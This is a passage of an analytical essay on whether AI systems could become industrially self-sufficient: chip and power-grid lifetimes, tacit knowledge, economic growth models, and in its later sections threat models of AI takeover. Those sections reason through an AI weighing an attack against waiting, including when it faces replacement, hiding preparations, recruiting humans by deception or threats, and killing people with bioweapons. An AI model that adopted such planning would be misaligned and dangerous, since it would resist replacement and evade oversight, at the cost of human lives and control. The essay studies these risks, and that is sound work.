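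Load and cooling also change these figures. On Titan, GPUs failed sooner if they were farther from the cool air or more heavily used. *SSH-Net* (2026), a later analysis of the same records, uses a GPU's position in the room as a stand-in for its temperature. Heavy use slows a chip's circuits by 10 to 40% as they age, according to *SLOTH* (2025). A chip whose signals take 40% longer can still work if it runs at about 70% of its original speed. Newer designs may be more fragile, since *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that memory errors are about three times as frequent on Nvidia's H100 as on its predecessor, the A100.

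Operators already keep spares. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week while training on 60 servers, with four more held in reserve. Cui and colleagues estimated that larger systems would need 5 to 20% extra capacity. A machine population willing to shrink could switch off most of its servers and keep them as spares, already wired in. If it ran a tenth of its chips at a time, each lasted six years in use, and the rest did not age, the reserve would last (10 − 1) × 6 = 54 years. That is an upper limit, because stored electronics do age as contacts corrode and capacitors dry out, but the population could still last for decades.

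### A grid with nobody outdoors

Those chips also need electricity. As described earlier, SDStaff Una estimated that an unattended North American grid would mostly go dark within a day because nobody would be controlling it. If software had taken over every control room before people disappeared, it could match supply to demand and respond to alarms, which would remove the main cause of failure in the first hours.

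Over the following days, outdoor equipment would begin to fail. Protective switches disconnect a power line when lightning strikes it or a branch touches it, and many reconnect it automatically a moment later. If the branch is still touching the line, the power stays off until somebody removes the branch. Whenever a line or power plant went out of service, the remaining lines would carry more power, heat up and sag. The blackout of August 2003 began partly because lines in Ohio had sagged into trees that the utility had failed to trim. Pipelines would also need repairs at their pumping and compressor stations.

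Trees would become a bigger problem within months, since utilities normally cut them back every few years. Gas turbines need their burners inspected after one to a few years of running, and debris gradually blocks the water intakes of hydroelectric dams. Transformers can last 40 years, but a large one weighs hundreds of tonnes, and few places can make the special steel for its core. A region that lost several of them might stay disconnected until the machines could build replacements.

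A small population could avoid most of this by abandoning the grid. A server with eight H100s uses about 10 kilowatts. In a sunny place, 50 kilowatts of solar panels would supply that on average, and 140 kilowatt-hours of batteries would keep the server running through a 14-hour night. Cooling and cloudy weather would require more. The panels might last 25 years or more, but the batteries and the electronics that convert the panels' output would probably need replacing after 10 to 15 years. Somebody would have to install all this beforehand, or the robots would have to do it. Electricity would then run short at about the same time as the chips, because the machines couldn't make new parts for either.

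### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

To make new chips, the robots would have to run the chip plants. Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the equipment and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of workers know details such as which settings prevent a fault on one particular machine. This is tacit knowledge, like that of Asimov's cotton buyers, who judged cotton by touch.

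Nobody has run that experiment on chips, but the United States accidentally ran a similar one with Fogbank, a secret material used in its W76 nuclear warheads. It made Fogbank in the 1980s and later closed the plant. According to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, the government decided in 2000 to make it again. Government auditors, quoted in Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, found that the responsible agency had kept few records and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left.

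The engineers rebuilt the process for making Fogbank from the records they had, but the new material was not right. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* cites an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory that traced the problem to a missing impurity. Fogbank needed this impurity, which had been in the old raw material but was removed by the modern process. The original workers had not known this either, so even thorough interviews with them would not have revealed it.

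Laboratory science has similar cases. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), a sociological study, followed researchers trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from written sources alone, and asking a go-between who had never built one didn't help. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings after it is set vibrating. Western laboratories could not match it for about twenty years, partly because they lacked the Russians' skill in supporting the crystal without damping it.

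Cotra replied to Lee that capable machines could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Fogbank supports this, because engineers recovered the process for making it after losing most of the people who knew it. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency claimed that the new material was at least as good as the original.

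But relearning takes time, and the existing chips would be failing in the meantime. If a wafer takes three months to go through the plant, only four full attempts a year can build on the results of the one before. Engineers shorten this by testing steps separately and trying many variations at once, and machines could do the same. If relearning still took ten years and the existing chips lasted six years on average, 19% of them would be left when the first new ones arrived. The plant's own equipment would also have aged, and ASML would no longer be supplying parts.

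Cotra also replies that companies will already have trained AI systems on the work, because automating chip production would be profitable. Wen and colleagues' repair software is a modest example. It learned from records of past repairs and from faults that experts had labelled, and it now finds faults more accurately than the hand-written rules it replaced. But experts need many months to label faults for each new type of machine, and technicians still do the repairs by hand. The interviewer, Clara Collier, objected that thousands of less profitable suppliers upstream have less reason to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill those gaps.

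Machines trained on existing work would keep a habit that matters even if nobody knows why it matters. But that training would not prepare them for a change of supplier that removes an unnoticed impurity. To handle that, they would need Cotra's first ability, to experiment, so her two replies work much better together than separately.

Yamakawa's *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024) lists 21 technologies that a self-sustaining AI would need, including the upkeep of chip factories, and tries to rate the difficulty of the whole problem. It concludes that complete independence could take more than a century at current technology levels. The ratings came from language models' opinions, so they are very weak evidence about how long anything would take.

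### How many people it takes now

In 2010 the science fiction writer Charles Stross estimated that it takes between 100 million and about a billion people to maintain the present level of technological civilisation. Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) quotes his estimate. The upper figure is roughly the population of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones.

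He reached the lower one by reasoning from specialities, as quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*. Civil aviation alone might need half a million people. Even a niche with only 500 experts needs teachers and has to train 20 new experts a year, which implies careers of about 25 years. Crooked Timber's *The Tasmania Effect* (2010) discusses the related idea that small populations lose skills. A reader there objected that a ship's crew with a good library could re-establish any skill they needed. The laser and Fogbank cases suggest that the reader was too optimistic about the library but may have been right about the crew. Crooked Timber's *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* reaches about 600 million by adding together the population of the United States, the people abroad who produce its imports, and those who supply them.

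Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agreed. TSMC and ASML together employ a little over 120,000 people, so nearly all of those tens of millions would have to work in mining, power, transport, chemicals and thousands of smaller suppliers.

None of these figures comes from a count of jobs. Stross's range spans a factor of ten, and it covers airlines and universities that machines might not need. His argument about training applies only weakly to machines, because one trained model can be copied to every robot in a niche and used indefinitely. Economists could improve on these guesses by using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to add up the labour behind a year's production of chips. The total would probably still be too low. If chips use 1% of a mine's copper, the calculation assigns them 1% of its miners,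 but the mine couldn't stay open with so few.

### Making do with older chips

A machine population might need fewer specialists if it settled for simpler chips. For instance, it could use the technology of the early 2010s, which prints with ultraviolet light of a longer wavelength, instead of ASML's most advanced printing machines. Both Nikon and ASML sell machines for the older method, and many more plants have staff who know how to use them.

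The loss of performance would be smaller than it sounds. Google used this older technology to make its first specialised AI chip, in use from 2015. The chip performs 92 trillion simple operations a second on about 40 watts. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion such operations a second on 700 watts, so 22 of the old chips would match its arithmetic speed with only about a quarter more electricity. Memory is a much bigger handicap. A language model has to read its stored numbers repeatedly as it produces text, and the H100 reads memory about 100 times as fast as the old chip. Matching that speed would take about 100 of the old chips and 4 kilowatts, though a new design with better memory could narrow the gap.

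But plants of that generation still need ultrapure silicon, crucibles, clean rooms, precise lenses and very pure chemicals. Using older technology would eliminate the need for the most difficult machine, but not for most of the supply chain.

Much older types of chip are far easier to make. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student, made a chip with about 1,200 transistors in his parents' garage. He used second-hand equipment and bought the wafers and chemicals from the industry that a machine population would have to replace. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, about as many as 67 million of his chips, so nobody could run a large AI model this way. But chips from the 1980s, with tens of thousands of transistors, are good enough to control a pump or a motor. A machine population could make those first and save its remaining advanced chips for the work that needs them.

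## How fast a population of machines could grow

A machine population that can make its own chips, even crude ones, can begin to replace its losses, but it grows only if it builds robots faster than they wear out.

### Copies per working life

Suppose that each robot, through its share of the work in mines, power stations and factories, adds *r* new robots a year, and that a fraction *d* of all robots retires each year. A population of *N* robots then changes at the rate

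d*N*/d*t* = (*r* − *d*)*N*

and grows only if *r*/*d* is more than 1. Since robots last 1/*d* years on average, *r*/*d* is also the number of copies that a robot contributes during its working life. With *r* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.2, robots last five years, each contributes one and a half copies, and the population doubles in ln 2/0.1, or about seven years. If poor bearings cut the average life to three years, *d* would rise to 0.33 and the same population would slowly shrink.

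Robots that people help to make do not count towards *r*. The 16,000 or so humanoids that Denain and Rivière estimated for 2025 came from factories with human workers and suppliers, so *r* is zero today. In *When will androids outnumber humans?*, Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026) distinguish "direct" production, in which an outside industry makes the robots, from "replicative" production, in which existing robots help to make new ones.

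In their model of replicative growth, a robot's productivity depends on how many robots there are:

*r*(*a*) = *r*₀e^(*Ka*)

Here *a* is the number of robots in billions, *r*₀ is the productivity of a robot in a very small population, and *K* sets how productivity changes as the population grows. A positive *K* could mean that a large population can support specialised plants, such as one that makes chips for a thousand factories. A negative *K* could mean that ore or electricity is running short. If *d* is 0.2, *r*₀ is 0.3 and *K* is −0.1, the population grows until it levels off at about 4 billion. If *r*₀ is only 0.18 but *K* is +0.1, any population below about 1.05 billion dies out and any larger one grows faster and faster.

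Zaccone and colleagues fitted the direct part of their model to a path from 10,000 humanoids in 2025 to a billion in 2050, based on a projection by the bank Morgan Stanley. If that trend continued, there would be about 4 billion humanoids and 10.2 billion people in 2100. They then added replicative growth from 2050. With robots that last ten years and *K* at zero, there would be as many humanoids as people by 2100 if *r* were about 0.13. Under a wide range of other assumptions, the required *r* was mostly between 0.095 and 0.34. For humanoids to catch up by 2050, their number would have to grow by 73.5% every year for 25 years.

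The condition that *r*/*d* must exceed 1 is true almost by definition, but the rest of the model depends on numbers that nobody has measured. The direct part is based on a market forecast, and there are no data for the replicative part because no robots yet reproduce in this way. Zaccone and colleagues describe their dates as conditional, not as forecasts. They also note that a single number for productivity cannot distinguish mining from chipmaking or assembly, and that full autonomy would require closure in all of these.

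### Von Neumann's growing economy

Von Neumann had already studied how separate industries grow together. His theory was published in German in 1937 and in English, as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, in 1945. It starts from the fact that industries make goods mostly from other goods, often in circles, where one good helps to make a second and the second helps to make the first. He also assumed that the supply of labour could grow without limit as long as workers received the necessities of life. This was a strange assumption about people, but it suits robots, because factories can make them.

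In a small example of the theory, an economy has 100 identical machines, divided between a steelworks and a machine works. Each machine in the steelworks makes 5 tonnes of steel a year, of which the steelworks uses 1 tonne. Each machine in the machine works turns 4 tonnes of steel into one new machine a year. Ten of the 100 machines wear out every year. The economy's growth depends on how it divides its machines.

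| In the steelworks | In the machine works | New machines in a year | Total after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 110 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 140 |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 110 |

In the first row, the machine works runs short of steel, and in the last, steel piles up because there are too few machines to use it. An equal division gives 40% growth, and if the economy keeps to it, the 140 machines become 196 a year later. No other division can sustain faster growth, so 40% is this economy's von Neumann growth rate.

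Now suppose every machine needs an operator. If the operators are people and there are only 100, growth stops at once because extra machines would stand idle. If the operators are robots, and making a robot takes a quarter as much steel and machine time as making a machine, the economy can build 40 machines with their robots each year instead of 50, so it grows by 30%. But if every machine also needs a chip that neither industry can make, the economy can build no more machines after its chips run out, and it shrinks by 10% a year.

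For an economy with many industries, every good has to satisfy the same balance:

output = amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out equipment + *g* × existing stock of equipment

The von Neumann growth rate is the largest *g* for which some mix of industries satisfies this for all goods at once.

### Binder's calculation from American industry

In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, calculated this rate for real industries. He mainly used the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which cover 398 industries. He added figures for how much equipment each industry has, how fast the equipment wears out and how many hours a week plants operate.

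Binder then replaced every worker with robots and computers, and left all other technology unchanged. He assumed that a robot body costs $30,000 and works almost around the clock. At $30 an hour for 8,760 hours, it does about $260,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. The computers that control it are in a data centre, where a server with eight GPUs costs about $425,000, including the building, cooling and power supply. One server supplies the computing for about 130 workers. That number relies on the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of how much computing would match a human brain, and the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude.

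With these costs, and with factories that stop only for maintenance, Binder's central estimate of the growth rate is 0.788 a year. This is a continuous rate, like *r* − *d*, so the economy would grow by a factor of e^0.788, or about 2.2, in a year. It would double in ten and a half months, close to the one year that NASA's team assumed for its lunar factory. The robot's six-week payback is much shorter than this doubling time because the economy must mostly duplicate other equipment and buildings. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1.1% today, and construction almost 20%. Robots account for 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%.

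An economy like this would easily satisfy the replacement condition. If its equipment wears out at 10% a year, it would produce about 0.89 units of new equipment a year for every existing unit, nearly nine times what replacement requires. Getting *r* above zero is the hard part, because machines would have to do every essential job, which Binder assumes they can.

He also tested how much other difficulties would slow the economy down.

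| Case | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 0.46 | 1.5 |
| Mines and wells need twice as much equipment | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Mines and wells need five times as much equipment | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| All energy from nuclear power | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| All energy from solar power with four-hour batteries | 0.45 | 1.5 |
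| Buildings enter use a year late on average | 0.60 | 1.2 |
| Twice the mining equipment, with buildings six months late and other equipment one month late | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| The same, with part of the output going to people | 0.32 | 2.2 |

Depletion would slow growth mainly by making oil and gas scarce. Binder expects the equipment needed per tonne to rise about one and a half times for iron and two to three times for copper, nickel, lead and zinc as the best ores run out. Together, these increases would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. People have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil, and building four times today's stock of equipment would use up most of the rest. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

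The solar figure is probably too high. Four hours of storage will not run a factory through the night, so a solar economy would need much bigger batteries or have to stop many of its plants at dusk, and either would slow its growth.

Construction delays matter more when growth is fast. At 0.788 a year, the economy grows almost fivefold in two years, so material that spends two years on a building site could have become nearly five times as much equipment elsewhere. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews could build a factory in three to six months. He counts only about half of the construction time as delay, because some of the material arrives near the end.

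The last row of the table describes an economy that serves people. Machines with no people to serve could grow faster, unless they used much of their output for things that do not help them grow, such as weapons or extra computing.

Binder believes the true maximum is higher than his central rate. In a later essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he points out that American factories use methods designed for human workers at human wages. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost.) A factory without people would need no offices or canteens, and its vehicles would need no cabs. He also reports similar results for other advanced economies.

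One weakness in the data works in the other direction. The tables average many firms into each industry and record everything in dollars. A machine that prints the finest chip patterns appears only as a dollar amount of machinery, so the tables don't show that only ASML makes it. They also don't show how much of an industry's knowledge its engineers have never written down. The calculation therefore assumes that every industry, along with its skills, can expand in proportion.

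### Starting from today's economy

The maximum rate applies only after the economy has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes a lot of consumer goods and services, but few machine tools and almost no capable robots. Binder modelled this change with a simpler table of 71 industries. In his model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again, because it is already large and needs a lot of equipment. Robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. He expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors compete for machinery and construction workers, and thinks factories might employ more people while the boom lasts.

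Simple arithmetic shows why the change takes years. Suppose the existing economy has a yearly output of *Y* and gives a fraction *s* of it to a fully automated sector, which reinvests all its own output and grows at rate *g*. After *t* years, that sector has equipment worth

(*sY*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1)

If it takes *k* dollars of equipment to produce a dollar of output a year, the automated sector will match the existing economy after

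*t* = (1/*g*) ln(1 + *gk*/*s*)

With *g* = 0.59, *k* = 3 and *s* = 13%, roughly the share the United States now invests in buildings and equipment, this takes about four and a half years. If *s* is only 0.1%, it takes a little under 13 years. Investing so little delays the growth by several years but does not prevent it.

During those years, the automated sector depends on an economy run by people. If everyone died at the start, it would have only the machines it already had and whatever its robots could salvage. The robots could take over idle factories and would not have to supply consumers, but they would have to do every job that people had still been doing.

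### Two rougher estimates

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar answer a year earlier in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note they described as rough. Their preferred method compares the value of a factory's equipment with the value the factory adds in a year. If a factory with $1 billion of equipment adds $500 million a year, all of it in new equipment, it takes two years to produce as much equipment as it started with.

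The note applies this to all American manufacturing in 2022, giving the official figures as $2.6 billion of value added and $5.4 billion of equipment and buildings. Both must be trillions. American manufacturing employs about 13 million people, so $2.6 billion would be only $200 of value added per worker that year, while $2.6 trillion would be a plausible $200,000. The mistake doesn't affect the result, because 5.4 divided by 2.6 is about 2.1 years in either case. The note's summary table also inverts the formula, dividing yearly output by capital, but the worked example uses the correct formula.

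Davidson and Hadshar then reduced the two years to about one or less, because they expected factories to run day and night and AI managers to improve productivity by a factor of two to four. The productivity factor is a guess, and the two-year starting point is somewhat optimistic. Part of the $2.6 trillion has to replace worn-out equipment, and the method omits power stations and oil wells, which need more equipment per dollar of output than most factories do.

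Davidson and Hadshar's other method, which they trusted less, starts from a worker's wage. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year, and a robot that worked day and night under expert direction might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At $100,000 each, robots would earn back their cost in five months. But that price applies only if the factories already exist. If the number of robots doubles, the number of factories has to double too, and the robots must pay for a new factory within one doubling time instead of over ten years. This raises the estimated doubling time to between one and two years. Savings on human managers and engineers reduce it to about one year.

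Their agreement with Binder is weaker support than it seems. They thank him for suggesting their main method, and both estimates use American data on equipment and output. Both also assume that robots can do all the work.

Davidson and Hadshar think growth would later speed up as robots became cheaper to make, and that doubling times might eventually fall to weeks or days. They base this estimate on how fast animals with brains can multiply. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks, and fruit flies in days. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that solar energy sets a longer minimum. If a power system takes *T* years to generate the energy used to make it, an economy that runs on it cannot grow faster than 1/*T* a year, and so cannot double in less than 0.69*T*. For today's large solar plants, *T* is about a year, which gives a minimum of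 about eight months. Lighter panels with shorter lives would lower this minimum, perhaps a great deal. Even so, the comparison with rats and flies is too generous, because both eat food in which plants have already stored the sun's energy.

### Customers, unautomated jobs and chips

Demand could limit growth, because factories produce things that somebody eventually wants to buy, and people may not want twice as much every year. Binder replies that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. He also expects companies and countries to reinvest heavily to keep up with their rivals. If two countries could both grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years. A machine population without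 people would need no customers, though something would still have to decide that it should keep expanding.

Most economists forecast much slower growth. Binder cites Daron Acemoglu (2024) as an example of those who expect AI to add a few percentage points at best. He also criticises a well-known estimate that AI will add about 1% to American GDP over ten years, because it essentially assumes that AI stays as capable as it was in 2023. But a forecast for the next decade and a calculation about full automation could both be right, because they concern different situations. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder says that slow-growth forecasts imply that full automation will not happen, and accepts that this may be correct. Vasco Grilo, reposting Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, made the related criticism that Binder's work shows such fast growth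 is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Even that possibility depends on machines being able to do all the work, which an input-output table cannot establish because it records industries run by people.

Binder gives some reasons to expect full automation. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two stiff fingers and no sense of touch, so he thinks robots mainly lack intelligence. This is a good reply to Brooks's argument about hands, at least for those jobs. Binder also notes that the economy he describes needs robots for mining, construction, machining, assembly and similar work, not robot doctors, lawyers or babysitters. But he writes that current AI systems are not close to AGI, and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

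Some jobs may resist automation for a long time. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold, or more than four doublings, before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 could do the remaining one. This would work only if people were available and could retrain for the remaining work, which would be difficult if that work were diagnosing faults in a chip plant. If machines were on their own and could not do one essential task, growth would stop as soon as they ran out of whatever that task produces.

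Chip production could also hold growth back. In Binder's figures, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46, though he writes that the effect would not be significant. The cost of computing could rise more than tenfold. If matching a brain took 100 times as much computing as he assumes, which may be within Carlsmith's range, each server would replace little more than one worker, and chips would become one of the economy's largest expenses. If his central estimate is right, a million servers could do the thinking for 130 million workers, and chips would probably not be the first thing to run short.

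How fast chip production can expand may matter more than its cost. Suppose chip output can double only every three years, while everything else could double every year. The number of robots would soon double only every three years too, unless their software became more efficient or simpler chips could do some of the work. The economy could make up for slow construction by building more chip plants at once, but only after the machines could supply everything a plant needs.

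## Whether an AI takeover needs self-sufficient machines

Binder's growth rates apply to machines that can already do every essential job. An AI that attacked humanity before such machines existed would still need people to do some of those jobs. Some writers conclude that an AI planning a takeover would have a strong reason to wait. Others think it could survive with much less than a complete industry, or could take control without killing the workers it needed.

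### The argument from dependence

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replied that both sides can lose a conflict, and that an AI which did this would probably lose too. Its argument has four steps:

1. AI systems depend on power stations, chip plants and other infrastructure that people run.
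2. An AI with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them.
3. Such an AI would therefore not kill everyone before it was confident that it could replace them.
4. It could gain that confidence only by practising, and people would notice the practice.

If every step of the argument holds, an AI that plans ahead will not cause extinction without warning. AI Impacts doesn't rule out an AI learning to replace people, but it argues that an untested plan would be a gamble, because even robots with excellent hands would have to learn each skill. It also thinks that noticing an AI making chips or maintaining a power grid would be much easier than telling whether the AI was lying about its aims.

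Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, calls an AI population self-sufficient if, with its supporting industry, it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. She agrees that AI systems would have to reach this point before they killed the last person, or they would die too.

Cotra's definition depends on what AI systems are already doing as well as what they can do. An AI might know how to run every power station in the world, but if people still run them on the day everyone dies, there may be no robots in place to take over. She expects that, besides making repairs, the AI population would need to find new materials as old sources ran out, cope with pollution from its own factories, and protect itself from rare events such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

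AI does depend on people today, as the first step says. A commenter on the AI Impacts post accepted that an AI would need people for at least some time, but thought the post exaggerated the difficulties because it never tried to solve them from the AI's side. The commenter wanted to know how long the need would last, which depends partly on the minimum an AI needs to keep running.

### One chip and two robots

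Some participants in the debate imagine that all humans have died and one AI as clever as von Neumann remains. It runs on a single chip powered by a solar panel and controls two robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres, and every chip can run another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from scavenged parts and repair one another. Panels last about 30 years and well-kept chips perhaps as long, so the AI would have decades to learn how to make new ones. Crude robots could be enough, since students have built remote-controlled ones for about $20,000 that can cook a meal.

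The other side points out that the power grid would fail within days and stop all this work. Solar panels answer that objection, and at least one sceptic has conceded that an AI with its own power could rebuild industry, though slowly and painfully. The same sceptic had earlier guessed that without trade, with few chips and with the easily mined ores gone, AI systems would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots. Even if chips lasted 20 years on average, fewer than one in a million would still work after 300 years. To survive, the AI would therefore have to restart chip production within decades rather than centuries.

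Optimists expect decades because they think the chip industry is more complicated than it has to be. Companies compete on cost, so they buy ASML's extremely complex equipment, which prints circuits onto wafers quickly. Machines on their own could draw the circuits with an electron beam instead, which is much slower but needs simpler equipment.

A rough calculation supports them on this point. Companies that make the master patterns for chip printing already use electron-beam machines, which take around ten hours to cover a fifth of a wafer's area. At that speed, one layer of a wafer would take about two days, and matching a single ASML machine would take thousands of electron-beam machines. But a small population doesn't need that much output. If a chip has 60 patterned layers, one electron-beam machine could finish about three wafers a year, each holding about 60 large processors. A population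 with 100,000 chips that last 20 years needs 5,000 new ones a year. Making them would take about 30 electron-beam machines, or more if the patterns are very fine or many chips are faulty.

This would remove the need for ASML but not for the rest of the supply chain, and the robots would have to maintain the electron-beam machines.

The scenario also assumes that a very capable AI fits on one chip. Today's largest models need many chips working together. If an AI needed thousands of them, with fast connections and cooling, two robots and some rooftop panels could not keep it running. The sceptics expect the first dangerous systems to be this large. A takeover by one of them would be much closer to the suicide AI Impacts describes than one by a later, more efficient system.

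### Workers who stay alive

An AI could avoid needing self-sufficient machines by keeping people at work. AI Impacts considers whether an AI might enslave or persuade people with the necessary skills until it had learned those skills itself. It argues that the AI would have to win over all of these people, in many countries, which is harder than persuading a chosen few.

An AI takeover would not need self-sufficient machines if human workers kept doing their jobs, and most of them could do so without agreeing to the takeover or even knowing about it. A copper miner in Chile supplies the AI industry today without having any opinion of it, and would probably keep going to work if the mine's owners were secretly taking orders from an AI. The AI would need influence over the people who pay wages and command police forces, who are far fewer than the workers.

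Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, described a takeover of this kind in 2022 in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*. He counted humanity as defeated if AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, so extinction was only one of the possible outcomes. He also assumed AI systems no cleverer than people. Their advantage would be numbers. He supposed that training the first such system, in about 2036, would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ a second. The computing used for training could then run copies for

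10³⁰/10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

or about 300 million years in total. That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population.

People could still switch off the servers, so in Karnofsky's Cold Takes scenario the AI systems set up an "AI headquarters", a property where they can safely run computers and factories. They recruit human allies with money, promises, deception or threats, and the allies rent or buy the site, so it officially belongs to people. The AI systems could later acquire enough weapons to make governments hesitate to attack the site, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. Meanwhile, the systems can buy chips, electricity and building materials like any other customer. Karnofsky does not explain how they would manage if they then killed their suppliers, because his definition of defeat does not depend on it.

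*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional forecast with two endings, follows the change from human workers to robots in more detail. In the ending where the United States and China keep racing, their governments create special economic zones in 2028 and let AI plan them. People who have lost their jobs move there for very high pay. They build factories while the AI directs every detail of their work through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of that year the zones make a million robots a month, about 750 times the rate at which the world made humanoids in 2025. By late 2029 people are obsolete except in a few niche industries. The AI kills them with biological weapons in mid-2030, after the robot economy has used up the land that people don't occupy.

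These events follow the order the dependence argument predicts. The AI in the story considers an open coup in late 2027 and decides against it, because people could probably still shut it down. In the scenario's summary, it releases the weapon only "once a sufficient number of robots have been built". The dates are much more doubtful than the order. The authors added a note in November 2025 that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, agreed that a superintelligent AI would at some point be limited by its inability to act directly on the physical world, but he thought it could build a robot economy within months by converting car factories. Denain and Rivière allow six to ten months to convert one American car plant, which leaves little time for the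 makers of gearboxes and chips to catch up.

The killing might also fail. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, argues that death by biological weapon is far from certain, and that the AI 2027 scenario gives only one side the benefit of powerful AI. If an AI still depended on people, killing only some of them could be its worst outcome, because the AI would lose much of its workforce and face hostile survivors.

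Even a self-sufficient AI might not aim to kill anyone. A comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* puts the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths closer to 50% than 99%, and estimates that killing people would increase an AI's resources by only about one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. One part in a billion is reasonable for an AI that can expand into space, because the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. It would be far too low for an AI confined to the Earth, where people occupy much of the best land. The comment also warns that industry growing as fast as possible could wreck the human habitat and kill many people incidentally. People could therefore survive after their labour was no longer needed, but that labour would no longer protect them.

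### Preparations in plain sight

According to *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an AI would need robotic industry on the scale of the whole world economy before it attacked, and could have difficulty hiding that industry. Building underground would help hide it but would cut the machines off from sunlight. The scavenging scenario suggests that survival needs a much smaller base, but that base would also be visible.

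But people may see this preparation and welcome it. Nobody has to hide a chip plant that runs without workers, because its owners would boast about it. Cotra expects AI companies, chip makers and their suppliers to automate their own work as soon as AI is good enough, with a delay of at most a couple of years. In *AI 2027*, the factories are in official zones and investors put trillions of dollars into them. The AI gets all the practice it needs as part of its job. The difference between preparing for a takeover and ordinary business would be the AI's intention, which AI Impacts itself thinks people would find hard to detect.

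This is the weakest step of the argument. People would see practice as a warning only if they had already decided that some amount of automation was dangerous, whatever the AI's motives seemed to be.

Karnofsky also expected some warning signs, such as occasional AI systems caught stealing or lying, but he noted that revolutions can go from quiet to open fighting very quickly once the rebels see a chance to win. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Cold Takes replied that people take different sides in a civil war, whereas almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover and so have a reason to unite against it. The commenter admitted that humanity has an imperfect record of uniting against global problems.

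### Reasons not to wait

AI Impacts accepts that its argument doesn't apply to an AI without long-term goals, but adds that such an AI would have less reason to seize resources or kill anyone. It also mentions that some people kill others and then themselves, so an intelligent being may destroy its enemies even if it dies as a result. An AI could do the same if it cared more about some result than about surviving, or if a person ordered it to.

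An AI that does want to survive might also attack too early. Let *s* be the chance that it could sustain itself after killing everyone now, and *w* the chance that it would gain control by waiting. If control is all it wants, waiting is better only when *w* is greater than *s*. There are good reasons to think *s* is very small today, but *w* may be small too. If a company plans to replace its AI in three months, *w* might be 1%, and a reckless plan with a 2% chance of success would look better. The AI could also overestimate *s*, just as people often overestimate the chances of untested plans.

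Biology might offer a shortcut past robots and chip plants. In their 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Lee discussed superintelligent systems directing people and robots in laboratory research to create tiny, self-replicating, partly biological machines. A bacterium is far smaller than NASA's 100-tonne seed but has full closure, since it makes all its own parts from simple nutrients. AI 2027 imagines artificial algae that double twice a day. Starting from one gram, they would need about 58 doublings, or a month, to produce a kilogram for every square metre of ocean. They would run short of nutrients well before that, as Dneprov's crabs ran short of metal.

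A bacterium can't run an AI model, so a designer would have to grow something that computes, perhaps like a brain in a vat, or get the organisms to build ordinary hardware. Nobody knows how to do either. Lee doesn't rule out such machines, but he thinks they might take decades. As a comparison, he notes that aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, yet engineers are nowhere close to building a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Other sceptics expect that even a superintelligent AI would need at least a year of real experiments.

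People would presumably do much of that laboratory work at first, so an AI taking this route would still depend on them. But its preparations could be much harder to notice, because a biology laboratory fits into an ordinary building and looks like thousands of others.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

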